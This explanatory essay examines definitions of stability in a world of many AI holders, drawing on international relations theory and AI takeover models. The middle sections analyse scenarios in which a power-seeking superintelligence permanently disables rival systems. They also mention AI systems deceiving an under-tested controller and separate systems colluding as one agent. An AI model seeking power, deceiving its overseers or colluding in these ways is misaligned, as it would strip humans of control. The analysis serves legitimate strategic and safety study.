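# What "stability" means in a world where many actors hold capable AI

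## What the question asks and the terms it uses

In the study of international politics, stability is the tendency of an arrangement of power to last, to stay peaceful, or both. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s over which arrangement is most stable: one dominant state, two rivals, or many powers of comparable weight. People now have the same argument about artificial intelligence. Many states, companies and perhaps private individuals may come to hold capable AI, meaning systems that can do much of the skilled work that organizations have always needed people to do, from writing software to planning a military campaign. Some observers expect a balance in which nobody can dominate, while others expect a scramble that ends in war or in a single winner. Both groups argue in terms of stability but do not always mean the same thing by it.

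In a hypothetical world, ten states each have capable AI. Over fifty years they fight thirty wars, some of which kill millions. Provinces change hands and governments fall, but at the end all ten states are still independent, and none is much closer to ruling the rest than it was at the start. Someone who cares whether power stays divided can reasonably call this world stable, but someone who cares about avoiding war will say it isn't. A third person may want to know whether the ten societies' religions, languages and moral outlooks survived, which can't be determined from this description.

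### Centers of power and how to count them

A center of power, or pole, is an actor that can pursue its aims without another's permission and survive another's hostility. A rich city that its neighbor could easily occupy is not a pole, and neither is a well-defended province that takes orders from a distant capital. A system is unipolar if it has one pole, bipolar if it has two, and multipolar if it has three or more, as the ten-state world does.

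Scholars of international relations usually apply a stricter test. In *Unrest Assured* (2011), Nuno Monteiro borrows Kenneth Waltz's definition of a pole as a state with global interests that it can look after unaided. By that test he calls the world after the Cold War unipolar, with the United States as the only pole. Yet he also lists eight "major powers": China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United Kingdom. Each has nuclear weapons and a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war against any attacker, including the United States. If a center of power only has to survive hostility and act without permission, the same world has nine. Monteiro remarks that such definitions are neither right nor wrong and that readers should judge them by their usefulness. The looser test is more useful for questions about AI, because people's hopes and fears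 about wide access mostly concern the ability to resist others, and seldom the ability to police the globe.

Even experts who use the conventional categories disagree about how many poles there are. *Assumption Testing*, a paper from the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, describes the emerging distribution of power as "unbalanced multipolarity", partly because middle powers have made large economic gains alongside China. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in 2023 that the United States was still the only pole. Randall Schweller, in a 2026 book, sees an unbalanced bipolarity.

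Much of this disagreement is about how unequal the actors are, which a simple count doesn't show. The effective number of actors accounts for this inequality. It is one divided by the sum of the actors' squared shares. If ten states each hold a tenth of the world's computing capacity, each squared share is 0.01, the sum is 0.1, and the effective number is ten. If one state holds 55 percent and the other nine hold 5 percent each, the sum is 0.3025 + 9 × 0.0025 = 0.325, and the effective number drops to about three. The measure can understate the importance of small actors. North Korea's share of world power is tiny on almost any index, but it can still deter an invasion.

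Concentration can go further than unipolarity in Monteiro's sense. His unipolar world is anarchic, which in this literature means only that no authority stands above the states, and the weaker states keep a good deal of freedom. If the leading state controlled the external behavior of all the others, Monteiro would call it a hegemon, and his theory would no longer apply. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The ten states could create a singleton by treaty, without conquest, if they set up a world government that could enforce its decisions and fend off challengers.

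Bostrom also introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. An actor could have such an advantage and decline to use it, so having one doesn't by itself make the actor a singleton. Much of the anxiety about AI is that a state or company will gain this kind of lead, and much of the case for spreading AI widely is that doing so would prevent anyone from gaining it.

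The policy most often at issue is the release of open weights. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model responds to input. When a developer publishes them for download, anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall it. A downloaded model may not help make its holder a center of power, since the holder still needs chips, electricity and much else.

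### Durability and peace in one definition

Political scientists encountered the ambiguity of "stability" long before anyone applied the word to AI. *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (Deutsch and Singer, 1964) defines a system's stability as the probability that it keeps all its essential characteristics, that no single nation comes to dominate, that most of its members survive, and that no large-scale war breaks out. For an individual nation, the paper defines stability as the probability that it keeps its independence and territory without running a serious risk of a war for survival.

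The ten-state world does well on the middle two conditions but fails the one on war. Whether it keeps its "essential characteristics", the least precise phrase in the definition, depends on what one counts as essential. The survival condition is also more lenient than it sounds, because "most" allows four of the ten states to disappear. A system can fail that condition without one nation becoming dominant. Deutsch and Singer cite the historian Arnold Toynbee on the Italian city-states, whose number fell from 70 or 80 in 1300 to ten in 1527, a loss of more than four fifths.

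A single probability for all four conditions is also hard to interpret. The chance that they are all met can't exceed the chance of meeting the least likely one. One system might have a 95 percent chance of avoiding large-scale war and a 50 percent chance of avoiding domination, while another has those figures reversed. Neither could have more than a 50 percent chance of meeting all four conditions, and their overall chances might well be the same. Anyone choosing a policy needs the separate figures to see that the main danger is domination in the first system and large-scale war in the second.

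The definition does not include plurality of values. All ten states could survive in peace, with none dominant, while a single creed or way of life replaced every other in all of them. One could include values by counting diversity as an essential characteristic of the system, but the three conditions Deutsch and Singer spell out concern nations and wars. The omission is reasonable in an article about the balance of power, but it matters more for a technology that may come to teach, advise and entertain a large part of humanity.

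*The Stability of a Bipolar World*, which Waltz published in the same year, also defined stability as a matter of a system's "durability, as well as of the peacefulness of adjustment within it", as Monteiro quotes him. Deutsch and Singer expected war to become rarer and milder as a system moved from two poles toward many, while Waltz thought two poles safer. Because their definitions were broadly similar, this was a real disagreement about how the world works.

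By 1979 Waltz had changed what he meant by stability. Chapter 8 of *Theory of International Politics* defines it by a system's structure. A system is stable if it remains anarchic and the number of its principal powers does not change in a way that would lead an observer to expect different behavior from states. If one great power declines and another takes its place, the system is as stable as before. The definition no longer refers to war, so one can ask whether systems that last are also peaceful. If peace were part of what "stable" means, "stable systems are peaceful" would be true by definition and no historical evidence could count against it.

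Waltz argued that peace and stability need not go together. In *Uluslararası Politikanın Değişen Yapısı* (2008), the authorised Turkish translation of his 1993 article *The Emerging Structure of International Politics*, he observes that people habitually conflate the two and take the outbreak of a major war as a sign that the system is unstable. He reasons that a system that survives a major war has shown that it is stable. He therefore considers the multipolar world highly stable but also highly prone to war, and the bipolar world that followed highly peaceful but, to his regret, less stable. In a footnote he names his own 1964 article as an instance of the confusion and writes that he has "since corrected the error".

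The history behind this judgment shows that a system can count as stable in Waltz's later sense even when little of it survives. By his count, twelve states were great powers at some point over more than three hundred years. Seven held that rank when the Second World War began and two when it ended. The system lasted through those centuries only in that there were still several great powers, while the members of the group kept changing. The comparison with bipolarity also rests on very few cases, essentially one long European period and one Cold War. Not every other candidate fits. Scholars sometimes list Rome and Sasanian Iran, which faced each other from 224 to 628, as a bipolar pair, but theirs was a regional system and not a world of sovereign states. Waltz showed that durability and peace do not always go together, but he did not establish that systems with many poles generally outlast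 those with two.

Scholars continued to define stability differently after the correction. In a 1999 article on unipolarity, Wohlforth returned to the 1964 formula and required both durability and peace. Because there were so many definitions, Monteiro stopped using the word and wrote about durability and peacefulness separately.

### What a claim of stability must specify

"Stability" is used so widely in the debate over AI that giving up the word is hardly an option. Readers can instead ask anyone who calls a world stable to specify what lasts, among whom, against which disturbance, and for how long.

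The dispute over Waltz's definitions of stability was about what has to last. It could be the number of great powers, their identities, the peace between them, or something he and his critics did not discuss, such as a range of moral traditions.

Who is at peace matters just as much. Waltz's peaceful Cold War was a peace between the great powers, and he says that many wars took place on the periphery. The contrast is even sharper in Monteiro's unipolar world, where great powers cannot fight each other because there is only one. Yet the United States was at war in thirteen of the twenty-two years after the Cold War ended, by Monteiro's count. He therefore sorts wars by the rank of the two sides, which gives six kinds, from a war between great powers to a war between two minor powers. Unless a writer gives the ranks, "peace" could mean the absence of any of the six.

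Stability is also always relative to some disturbance. The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson, who wrote equations for arms races, called a set of conditions stable if the system would return to its equilibrium after a push. On this view, we don't know how stable a system is if it has never been pushed, and one that recovers from small shocks may still break under a large one. Multipolar Europe survived three centuries of wars before the Second World War ended it. In a footnote, Deutsch and Singer exclude any radical change in the quantity or effectiveness of weapons from their argument. Capable AI might cause such a change, so their favorable view of multipolarity does not carry over to it without further argument. The theft of a leading model, or the simultaneous failure of a system on which half of the ten states rely, would test a world of many AI holders in other ways.

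Whether a world is stable also depends on the period considered. Deutsch and Singer thought that multipolar systems under balance-of-power rules destroy themselves in the long run. They still preferred them because tight bipolar systems seemed to them worse over both short and long periods, and because a move toward multipolarity might give people time to find a better basis for order. If the chance of a large-scale war is a constant 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one is about 90 percent over ten years and about 37 percent over a hundred. People who agree on these numbers can still disagree about whether that world is stable or doomed. Lock-in, a state in which values or institutions become very hard to change for a very long time, is also a kind of stability, but one that most people would dread if the values were bad.

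The claim that "a world with many holders of AI would be stable" could be made specific enough to argue against by saying, for example, that at least six of the ten states will keep their independence for thirty years, even if one of them gains a two-year lead in AI.

People who debate the spread of AI mean three main things by "what lasts". Some mean persistence, in which many independent centers of power continue to exist. Some mean peace, in which those centers don't fight large-scale wars with each other. Others mean plurality of values, in which many moral, religious and cultural outlooks last and can shape how people live. They also differ on whether the power that counts is that of states, firms, communities or individuals. Peace is a familiar idea for states, but firms mostly compete without armies, and an individual may be in less danger from war than from a neighbor with a dangerous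 tool or a government with a better one. Persistence among states also doesn't guarantee persistence among firms, since ten states could all stay independent while a single company in each ran every AI system that citizens were allowed to use.

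## Stability as the survival of many independent centers of power

People who use "stability" to mean persistence mainly fear that one actor will take all the power. They can tolerate considerable disorder, even wars, as long as no state, company or AI system reaches a position from which nobody can remove it. The ten-state world is stable by that test.

### The case against a single controller

In the essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on AI and neurotechnology, argues for many independent centers of power, but she doesn't use "stability" to mean their survival. She writes that a global authority in charge of one superintelligent system "might maintain global stability through stringent surveillance and enforcement", though she worries about what such an authority would become. She counts "inherent instability"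 among the risks of a world with many AI holders, any of whom might attempt a takeover.

If a single organization holds ultimate power, one danger is corruption. People inside it will compete for control, and the competition favors the ruthless. Choosing decent founders helps only until the first struggle over succession. The organization is also a single point of failure. An accident there could harm everyone, and thieves and extortionists would have an obvious target.

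A single controller is also hard to correct. It could lock in values that much of the world rejects, or drift from its purpose without anyone intending harm, as Duettmann thinks the boards that approve research on human subjects have done. She also expects one organization to put less effort into trying to break its own AI systems than a field of competitors would, which would make it easier for those systems to deceive it.

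Her appeal to history is less convincing. She writes that unipolar government has coincided with totalitarianism and even genocide, but no one has ever governed the world, so her evidence must come from dictatorships within single countries. Those regimes had foreign rivals, and there were places abroad where people could flee. A world government would have neither check, which may make it worse than those dictatorships, though we can't infer from them how much worse.

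Having many centers of power may also help with alignment, the task of getting an AI system to pursue the aims people want it to pursue. If the first very powerful system will control everything, its developers have only one chance to align it, whereas with many systems of similar strength, people can learn from a failure and do better with the next one. Engineers have seldom solved a hard problem without that kind of feedback. The methods now used to align language models came from years of trial on weaker models, and probably no one in 2015 could have worked them out on paper.

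The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add a thought experiment in which each new superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. If only one is built, it will probably be misaligned. If a great many are built, about a tenth will be aligned, and people may be able to survive as part of a coalition, much as small states do.

The argument depends on the systems' failures being independent. If each of ten systems has an independent 10 percent chance of being aligned, the probability that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If all ten developers use the same flawed method, the probability may be no better than 10 percent. A reader who replied to the draft of *The Polarity Problem*, which contains the thought experiment, thought a world with nine hostile systems and one friendly one was unlikely for a similar reason. Competition may also wear down the values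 of systems that start out well aligned. The chance to learn from failures is useful only if the failures are survivable, so the other actors must be able to contain a system that goes wrong.

### The lag-attack-defense model

Whether they could depends on timing, which *The Polarity Problem* mostly deals with. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine two AI systems that act on their own, plan strategically and seek power. The first to appear has a reason to disable the other before it can interfere. In their model, an "attack" is any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has not yet put up a defense.

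Four lengths of time describe the situation. Takeoff time (TT) runs from a system's creation until it acts autonomously and can plan an attack or a defense. Lag time (LT) is the delay between the start of the first system's takeoff and the start of the second's. Attack time (AT) and defense time (DT) are how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack or a defense.

If the first system's takeoff begins at time zero, its earliest possible attack comes at TT + AT. The second system begins later, by LT, and then has to go through its own takeoff before it can start on a defense, which it finishes at LT + TT + DT. The first system wins if

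TT + AT < LT + TT + DT,

which simplifies to

AT < LT + DT.

Takeoff time appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels. A takeoff that lasts five years instead of a week delays the attack and the defense equally, so the second system is no better or worse prepared when the attack comes. The inequality also favors whichever system is first, because a defender that starts later loses even if it works exactly as fast as its attacker.

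Since nobody knows these durations, the authors treat each as a normally distributed quantity and calculate how likely it is that AT will be smaller than LT + DT. They give two cases, without specifying a unit:

| Lag time | Attack time | Defense time | Probability of a single winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (standard deviation 3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | about 1 |
| 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | about 0.003 |

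If the unit is days, the leader in the top row can attack on day 6 after its takeoff, and its rival can't have a defense until day 63. In the bottom row, the leader can't attack until day 30, and its rival's defense is ready on day 18. For the leader to win there, the durations would have to differ from their averages by 12 days in total, which is 2.75 standard deviations.

These probabilities are extreme because the assumed uncertainties are small. If the standard deviations of the lag and attack times in the bottom row were 6 instead of 3, the chance of a single winner would rise from 0.3 percent to 8 percent. If the average lag were 27 instead of 15, the chance would be 50 percent. The paper also describes a cruder method that needs only a ranking of the three durations. Someone who expects the lag to last months, an attack to take days, and a defense to take about half as long as an attack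 might conclude that the chance of a single winner is at least 92 percent.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that defense will take longer than attack, drawing on cybersecurity research. An attacker has the advantage when both sides invest little, because it needs to find only one flaw that the defender has overlooked. If both invest heavily, the defender may find nearly all the flaws and gain the advantage.

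### What the model assumes

The simple version of the model rests on eight stated assumptions:

- The first system either attacks or pursues other goals, and the second either defends or pursues other goals.
- Both attack or defend as soon as they can.
- Both know which of them is first.
- There are only two of them.
- An attack succeeds if, and only if, the target has not completed its defense.
- They interact only once.
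- Neither knows what the other has decided.
- They cannot avoid conflict by bargaining.

A ninth assumption is that both takeoffs last equally long, which lets takeoff time cancel out. If the second system's takeoff takes three months longer, perhaps because its developers pause to align it, the lag grows by three months.

The authors think that letting each system choose between attack and defense changes little, because the leader would still rather attack and the laggard would still rather defend. Whether the leader attacks automatically matters much more. An actor that weighs the possible outcomes will attack only if its chance of success exceeds a threshold, which depends on how bad failure would be. Suppose victory is worth 100 to it and leaving the rival alone is worth 50. If a failed attack would leave it with 40, it should attack whenever its chance of success is above 17 percent.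 If retaliation and lost trade would leave it with −400 instead, that chance must be above 90 percent.

Uncertainty about who is ahead also discourages attacks. With the durations in the top row of the table, the leader is sure to win, but a laggard would need 66 days to complete an attack that the leader could defend against in 3. A system that thinks it has an even chance of being the leader therefore has at best an even chance of success against a rival that defends itself. If it turns out to be the laggard, it has also used time on the attack that it needed for its own defense.

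Additional rivals make victory harder, because an attacker has to defeat all of them and divide its resources among the attacks. If one of the ten states had a 90 percent chance of beating each of the other nine, and those chances were independent, it would have a 39 percent chance of beating them all. The same reader of the draft argued that more realistic models would instead favor the leader, which could use its information and resources in many ways that don't look like a single attack.

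The model assumes a single interaction, which matters particularly for persistence. A system that completes its defense is safe for good in the model, but real centers of power have to survive for decades, during which new weapons may reopen the contest. If each round carried the 0.3 percent risk from the bottom row, the chance that one actor had won within a hundred rounds would be 26 percent. The model covers whether a second center of power survives its first dangerous encounter, and many independent centers could emerge that way without lasting.

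The assumption that bargaining fails is just as important. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend it by pointing to a commitment problem, in which a laggard gains nothing by making concessions to a leader that will still want to attack afterward. They acknowledge that large gains from trade might give the leader a reason to keep its word.

The authors prefer a world with several superintelligences. To make one more likely, they suggest limiting the resources available to all AI systems. If an attack takes 100 days, a defense takes 50, and the defender starts 51 days after the attacker, the attacker wins by a day. If scarcer resources make both attack and defense take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days and the defender is ready after 126. The authors are less sure about increasing the number of AI projects. More projects should mean shorter lags, but they also make it harder for humanity to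 decide not to build such systems or to detect and disable dangerous ones.

### How large a lead has to be

An actor might also come to dominate without a sudden attack, by growing faster than everyone else. Many people expect this to happen once AI systems can improve their successors. If everyone follows the same path and capability doubles every *D* months, an actor with a lead of *L* months is 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as its nearest rival. The leader will therefore pull far ahead only if *D* is much shorter than *L*. With a six-month lead, it is about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

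Several things could keep the doubling time long. Training a large model takes months, and building chip factories, power plants and data centers takes longer. If each improvement makes the next one harder, followers catch up. Rivals that are each weaker than the leader may also be stronger together, and they have strong reason to combine once they notice the leader pulling ahead. To dominate them, the leader has to turn its better AI into military or political power before they combine.

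This seems to contradict the lag-attack-defense model, in which the speed of takeoff makes no difference. They disagree because the model assumes that an attack always succeeds against an unfinished defense and always fails against a finished one, so it is irrelevant how much more capable the attacker is. Bostrom, whose view Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss in a footnote, thinks it matters a great deal. In his example, a project needs nine months to take its AI from human level to a "crossover point" and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead then reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches even the crossover point. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that the pace and shape of takeoff do matter if the odds of victory depend on relative capability.

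### The gap between leading developers in 2026

Leads in AI have become short. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index of model capabilities for about a year after its release in March 2023. The longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The record has passed from one developer to another 12 times, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data.

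Other comparisons also show a close race. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the top four companies were within 22 points of each other on a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. On the usual reading of such ratings, people would prefer the first company's model to the fourth's about 53 percent of the time. In early November, Souissi (2026), in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 59 on another index. Later that month, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same score.

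The gaps are wider between countries and between open-weight and closed models. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It also finds that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026.

Meanwhile, progress is speeding up. Globaia reports that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete on their own doubles every four months. *研究显示美企AI模型能力加速提升* (Wu, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes an 11-week study of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR found that by late October the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mainly because of AI-assisted research. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important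 parts of model training entirely by itself, but METR saw signs that it might. Before publication, Anthropic removed parts of METR's report, including estimates of algorithmic progress and, the researchers thought, most of the evidence behind their conclusions. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that OpenAI published similar but less alarming evidence in November, and that some people expect AI to be able to train a stronger successor without human help as early as the summer of 2027.

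The table below shows the ratio of a leader's capability to its follower's for each of these gaps, using task length as a rough measure of capability. The two-month column applies if the doubling time halves again, and the half-month column is hypothetical.

| Lead | Doubling every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every half month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (longest lead since GPT-4) | 1.7 | 2.8 | 64 |
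| 4 months (closed over open weights) | 2 | 4 | 256 |
| 7 months (US over China) | 3.4 | 11 | about 16,000 |

At the current pace, no developer is close to a runaway lead. Fast enough research could change that even if no developer's lead in months grew. The gap between states would become decisive sooner than the gap between companies because it is longer. These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, so they would not show a lead held by a company with a much stronger unreleased model.

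The same figures are less comforting under the lag-attack-defense model. A three-month lead is about 90 days. If the leader needed only 30 days to prepare an attack that permanently disabled its rivals, it would have more than enough time, however quickly they could defend themselves. Much therefore depends on whether a system less than twice as capable as its nearest rival could carry out such an attack at all. The targets would be states with armies and companies with their own advanced AI, and it is hard to see how so small an advantage could permanently disable them all. It is easier to imagine with the larger advantages on the right of the table.

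### Surviving and keeping one's share

An actor can survive and still lose most of what it had. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose (1989), in a book that applies game theory to international politics, distinguish stability from resource stability. They call a system stable if no state faces the possibility of losing its sovereignty. Resource stability requires that the distribution of wealth and power can change only because some economies are more vigorous than others.

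System stability in this sense requires more than survival. All ten states survived their thirty wars, but the system was not stable if one of them escaped conquest only because its enemy's general fell ill. The ten-state world lacked resource stability, because provinces changed hands by force.

Despite its name, resource stability also allows the balance of power to change. If one of the ten states automates its economy and comes to hold more than half of the world's computing power without taking anything by force, resource stability still holds. But that state may become able to conquer the rest, which would end system stability. With AI, this may be the most likely way for persistence to fail, since much of what people expect from the technology is faster growth.

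Some theorists doubt that many powers can remain independent without an authority above them. Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, studied a model in which states compete for a resource that helps them win wars, and no outside authority enforces agreements. They concluded that there is at least one such world, "albeit an abstract one", in which every state's sovereignty is secure. This refutes the claim that anarchy must end in domination, but it doesn't show how often anarchy turns out well. The model also assumes that the resource is infinitely divisible. Territory and computing power come fairly close to that, but a discovery that lets its owner disable other countries' nuclear weapons does not.

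The same distinction appears in proposals for AI treaties. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses AI chips with a built-in processor that could prove to outsiders how the chip has been used, or block certain uses. States could use such chips to offer each other two kinds of assurance. With a balance-of-power guarantee, they promise that AI development will not significantly change the relative power of the major states. A sovereignty guarantee allows the balance to shift, but states promise that their AI will not threaten another state's independence, in particular by making its nuclear deterrent useless.

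Sovereignty guarantees correspond closely to system stability. Balance-of-power guarantees go beyond resource stability, since they would also restrain a state that had done nothing except grow faster with the help of AI. States might cap the computing power used in training, but better algorithms would still get more out of the same hardware. They might also share their leading models, give each bloc the ability to switch off much of the others' AI computing power (similar to deterrence by sabotage but milder), or move all frontier development into one international project.

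Leading and lagging states will want different guarantees. A leader would much rather promise to respect others' sovereignty than guarantee a balance of power, because it can then keep most of the benefits of its lead. Aarne and Petrie point out that the sovereignty promise becomes harder to check over time. States can agree to restrict advanced missile defense, which they can already foresee as a threat to deterrence, but they would have to watch a country's entire research effort to be sure it wasn't inventing a threat nobody had thought of. By the time such a threat appeared, the lagging states might be too weak to object, so they have reason to press for a balance-of-power guarantee while they still have leverage.

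### Counting systems and counting owners

Whether the international project produces a multipolar world depends on whether we count owners or systems. Suppose the nuclear-armed states move all frontier AI development to one data center complex, inspect each other to make sure nobody is working elsewhere, and build a single superintelligent system that serves all their governments. Someone who counts owners will call this world multipolar, because no state has a decisive strategic advantage over the others. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein define polarity by the number of superintelligences, so they would call it unipolar. It is also a singleton in Bostrom's sense if the owners' joint decisions bind all of them.

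Whether each owner is a center of power depends on the terms of ownership. If every government has a veto over what the system does, none can use it without the others' permission. A government might still be able to pursue its aims by other means, and its nuclear weapons might let it survive the others' hostility, but only as long as the shared system can't neutralize those weapons. If one government's engineers secretly gained control of the complex, the number of centers of power might fall to one without any change in the number of AI systems.

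The two counts can also differ in the other direction. A single company might run thousands of different AI systems. Even separately owned systems might come to act as one. The reader who replied to *The Polarity Problem* suggested that AI systems could make agreements they are unable to break, and would then behave like a single agent pursuing a compromise among their goals.

Some arguments against a single controller concern who owns the AI, and others concern the system itself. Joint ownership by several governments helps prevent corruption and the lock-in of one party's values, since each government can resist another's attempt to take over. But the shared system is still a single point of failure, and its designers still have only one chance to align it. Ten independent states that all ran copies of one company's model would have a similar problem, because every copy would have the same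 flaws.

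## Stability as the absence of major war

People who put peace first would not call the ten-state world stable, although all ten states survive. A state's independence matters mainly for what it does for the people who live there, and thirty wars, some of which kill millions, defeat that purpose. War is also harder to reverse than a shift in power, because its deaths are permanent, while some countries have regained their independence after decades of foreign rule. A war fought with nuclear weapons, or with weapons that AI helps to invent, might leave no society able to enjoy the independence it fought for.

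Counting wars is a poor way to measure this kind of stability. Jack Levy's research survey *War and Peace* reports that great powers have fought each other about once a decade on average over the past five centuries, but that such wars have become rarer and more severe. There were only three in the twentieth century. Suppose the thirty wars of the ten-state world kill a million people each, or 30 million in total. Another world has no small wars, but over the same fifty years it has a 5 percent chance of a war that kills a billion people. Its expected toll is 50 million, even though it will very probably have no war at all.

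### Whether more powers mean more wars

Deutsch and Singer had two reasons for thinking that war is less likely when there are more than two powers, and increasingly so as their number grows. First, an opponent on one issue is often an ally on another, so disputes don't always set the same sides against each other, and powers that aren't involved can mediate. Second, each power has to divide its attention among more rivals, which leaves less for an arms race with any one of them.

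With *n* powers, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs could go to war. A power that divides its attention evenly gives each rival 1/(*n* − 1) of it. Whether the extra pairs raise the total risk of war more than the divided attention lowers it depends on how attention leads to war. The last two columns of this table illustrate this with the total risk across all pairs, relative to a world with two powers.

| Powers | Pairs | Attention per rival | Total risk if a pair's risk is proportional to one side's attention | Total risk if it is proportional to the product of both sides' attention |
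|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 45 | 11% | 5 | 0.56 |

If one hostile and attentive power is enough to start a war, a world of ten powers is five times as dangerous as a world of two. If both sides must be hostile and attentive, as in an arms race where each reacts to the other, the total risk falls as powers are added, but never below half the risk with two. These estimates assume that each power divides its attention evenly among the others. A larger number of powers looks safer in Deutsch and Singer's version, which adds the assumption that a power must give a rival some minimum share of its attention before the two come into armed conflict. With a minimum of 20 percent, five powers could still fight each other and ten could not. But real states divide their attention unevenly, and one that gives half of it to a hostile neighbor is as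 dangerous to that neighbor in a world of ten powers as in a world of three.

In his 1988 article *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz argues that the typical danger is miscalculation when there are many powers and overreaction when there are two. Two rivals know who threatens them, and each responds promptly to whatever the other does. Among several powers, it is unclear who should deal with a threat, so an aggressor can hope that the others won't unite. Waltz attributes this hope to Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor in 1914, and to Hitler.

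Alliances make the calculation harder. Waltz points out in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* that states in a multipolar world have to estimate the strength and cohesion of coalitions as well as of individual rivals. Five powers can split into two camps in 15 ways, and ten powers can do so in 511. Allies of similar strength can also drag each other into war. Germany needed Austria-Hungary as an ally in 1914, so when Austria-Hungary marched, Germany had to follow. By contrast, the United States could oppose Britain and France's attack on Egypt in 1956 because its security didn't depend on them.

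Waltz considers overreaction a lesser evil than miscalculation because at worst it wastes money on arms and perhaps leads to limited wars. This is the weakest step in his argument. An overreaction between nuclear powers could kill more people than any miscalculation in history, and a government that overreacts to a rumor about a rival's AI might bomb a data center. He also attributes part of the Cold War's calm to how little the superpowers depended on each other economically. But the United States and China, the most likely pair in a bipolar AI world, trade heavily and both rely on chips made in Taiwan.

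### What past wars can show

Frank Wayman argued that the two sides could both be right, because they meant different things by bipolarity. He separated the distribution of capabilities from the pattern of alliances in *Bipolarity and War* (*Journal of Peace Research*, 1984). Waltz's case rests on two powers being so strong that they don't need their allies. Deutsch and Singer were mostly worried about two hostile blocs with nobody in between. A system can have either feature without the other. During the Second World War there were several strong powers but only two camps, while by the early 1970s Europe had two superpowers and fairly loose blocs.

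Wayman tested both ideas on the major powers of 1815 to 1965, which numbered between four and eight at any time. He measured the system about every five years and compared the result with the amount of war in the next five, counted in nation-months (three states fighting for ten months make 30). He classed the system as bipolar in capabilities when the two strongest powers held more than half of the group's total. On this measure, the system was multipolar 34 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of the wars began in those years, so war was if anything slightly less frequent under multipolarity. However, three quarters of the wars that began in multipolar years were large, including both world wars, while three quarters of those that began in bipolar years were small.

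Wayman's results for alliances differ by century. In the twentieth, war declined as blocs loosened. The correlation was −0.56, so one accounts for about 31 percent of the variation in the other. In the nineteenth, looser alliances tended to come before more war. Wayman suggests that governments expecting a war may have left their blocs to keep their options open, in which case the loosening didn't cause the fighting.

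Waltz could object that this doesn't test his view. Wayman's cutoff makes the system bipolar for about two thirds of the period, and most of those years fall before 1945, when Waltz thinks the world was multipolar. The finding on large and small wars is therefore better evidence about concentrated power than about systems with two superpowers.

Other researchers reached different conclusions, partly because they counted differently. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita looked at alliance groupings among all states and found that in the twentieth century more groupings preceded more war. Wayman objects that, by this method, a grouping of Finland and Mongolia raised the number of possible pairings in 1960 from 45 to 55 and so counted as much as NATO. Michael Haas, whose *International Subsystems* (1970) also covers Asia and Hawaii, concluded that bipolarity brings fewer but longer wars. Thompson, in *Polarity,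 the Long Cycle, and Global Power Warfare* (1986), went back to 1494 and found that war was much more likely in multipolar years than in bipolar ones, and least likely when a single power came close to dominating.

On balance, the evidence supports Waltz on the size of wars but is mixed on their frequency. The Cold War is the only case of a worldwide system with two superpowers, and both had nuclear weapons for nearly all of it, so we can't tell whether the peace was due to there being only two superpowers or to their nuclear weapons. Luck may also have played a part. If great-power wars broke out at random an average of once a decade, the chance of 45 years without one would be 1 percent. At the twentieth century's rate of three in a hundred years, it would be 26 percent.

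### The gap between power and benefits

Counting powers also leaves out what they might fight about. Even for two states, scholars disagree about which distribution of power is safest. Some think equality restrains both sides, while others think a large inequality prevents war because the weaker state will give in. The political scientist Robert Powell noticed that inequality has two opposing effects, because a weak state is more willing to accept any given demand but a strong one demands more. His paper *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996) uses a model of bargaining to find out which effect is stronger.

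Let *p* be a state's chance of winning a war and *q* its present share of the territory or other benefits in dispute. When *p* equals *q*, neither side expects to gain from fighting, since war would on average reproduce the existing division and cost something as well. The danger grows with the gap between them. Powell works out a case in which neither state knows the other's cost of fighting, which could with equal likelihood be anything from zero to the full value of the prize. The probability of war is then

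|*p* − *q*| − |*p* − *q*|²

until the gap reaches one half, after which it stays at 25 percent.

The formula gives a zero probability of war if two states each have half the power and half the territory, or if one of them has 80 percent of both. But if a state with an 80 percent chance of winning holds only half the territory, the probability is 0.3 − 0.09, or 21 percent. Two equally strong states that hold 80 and 20 percent of the territory face the same risk.

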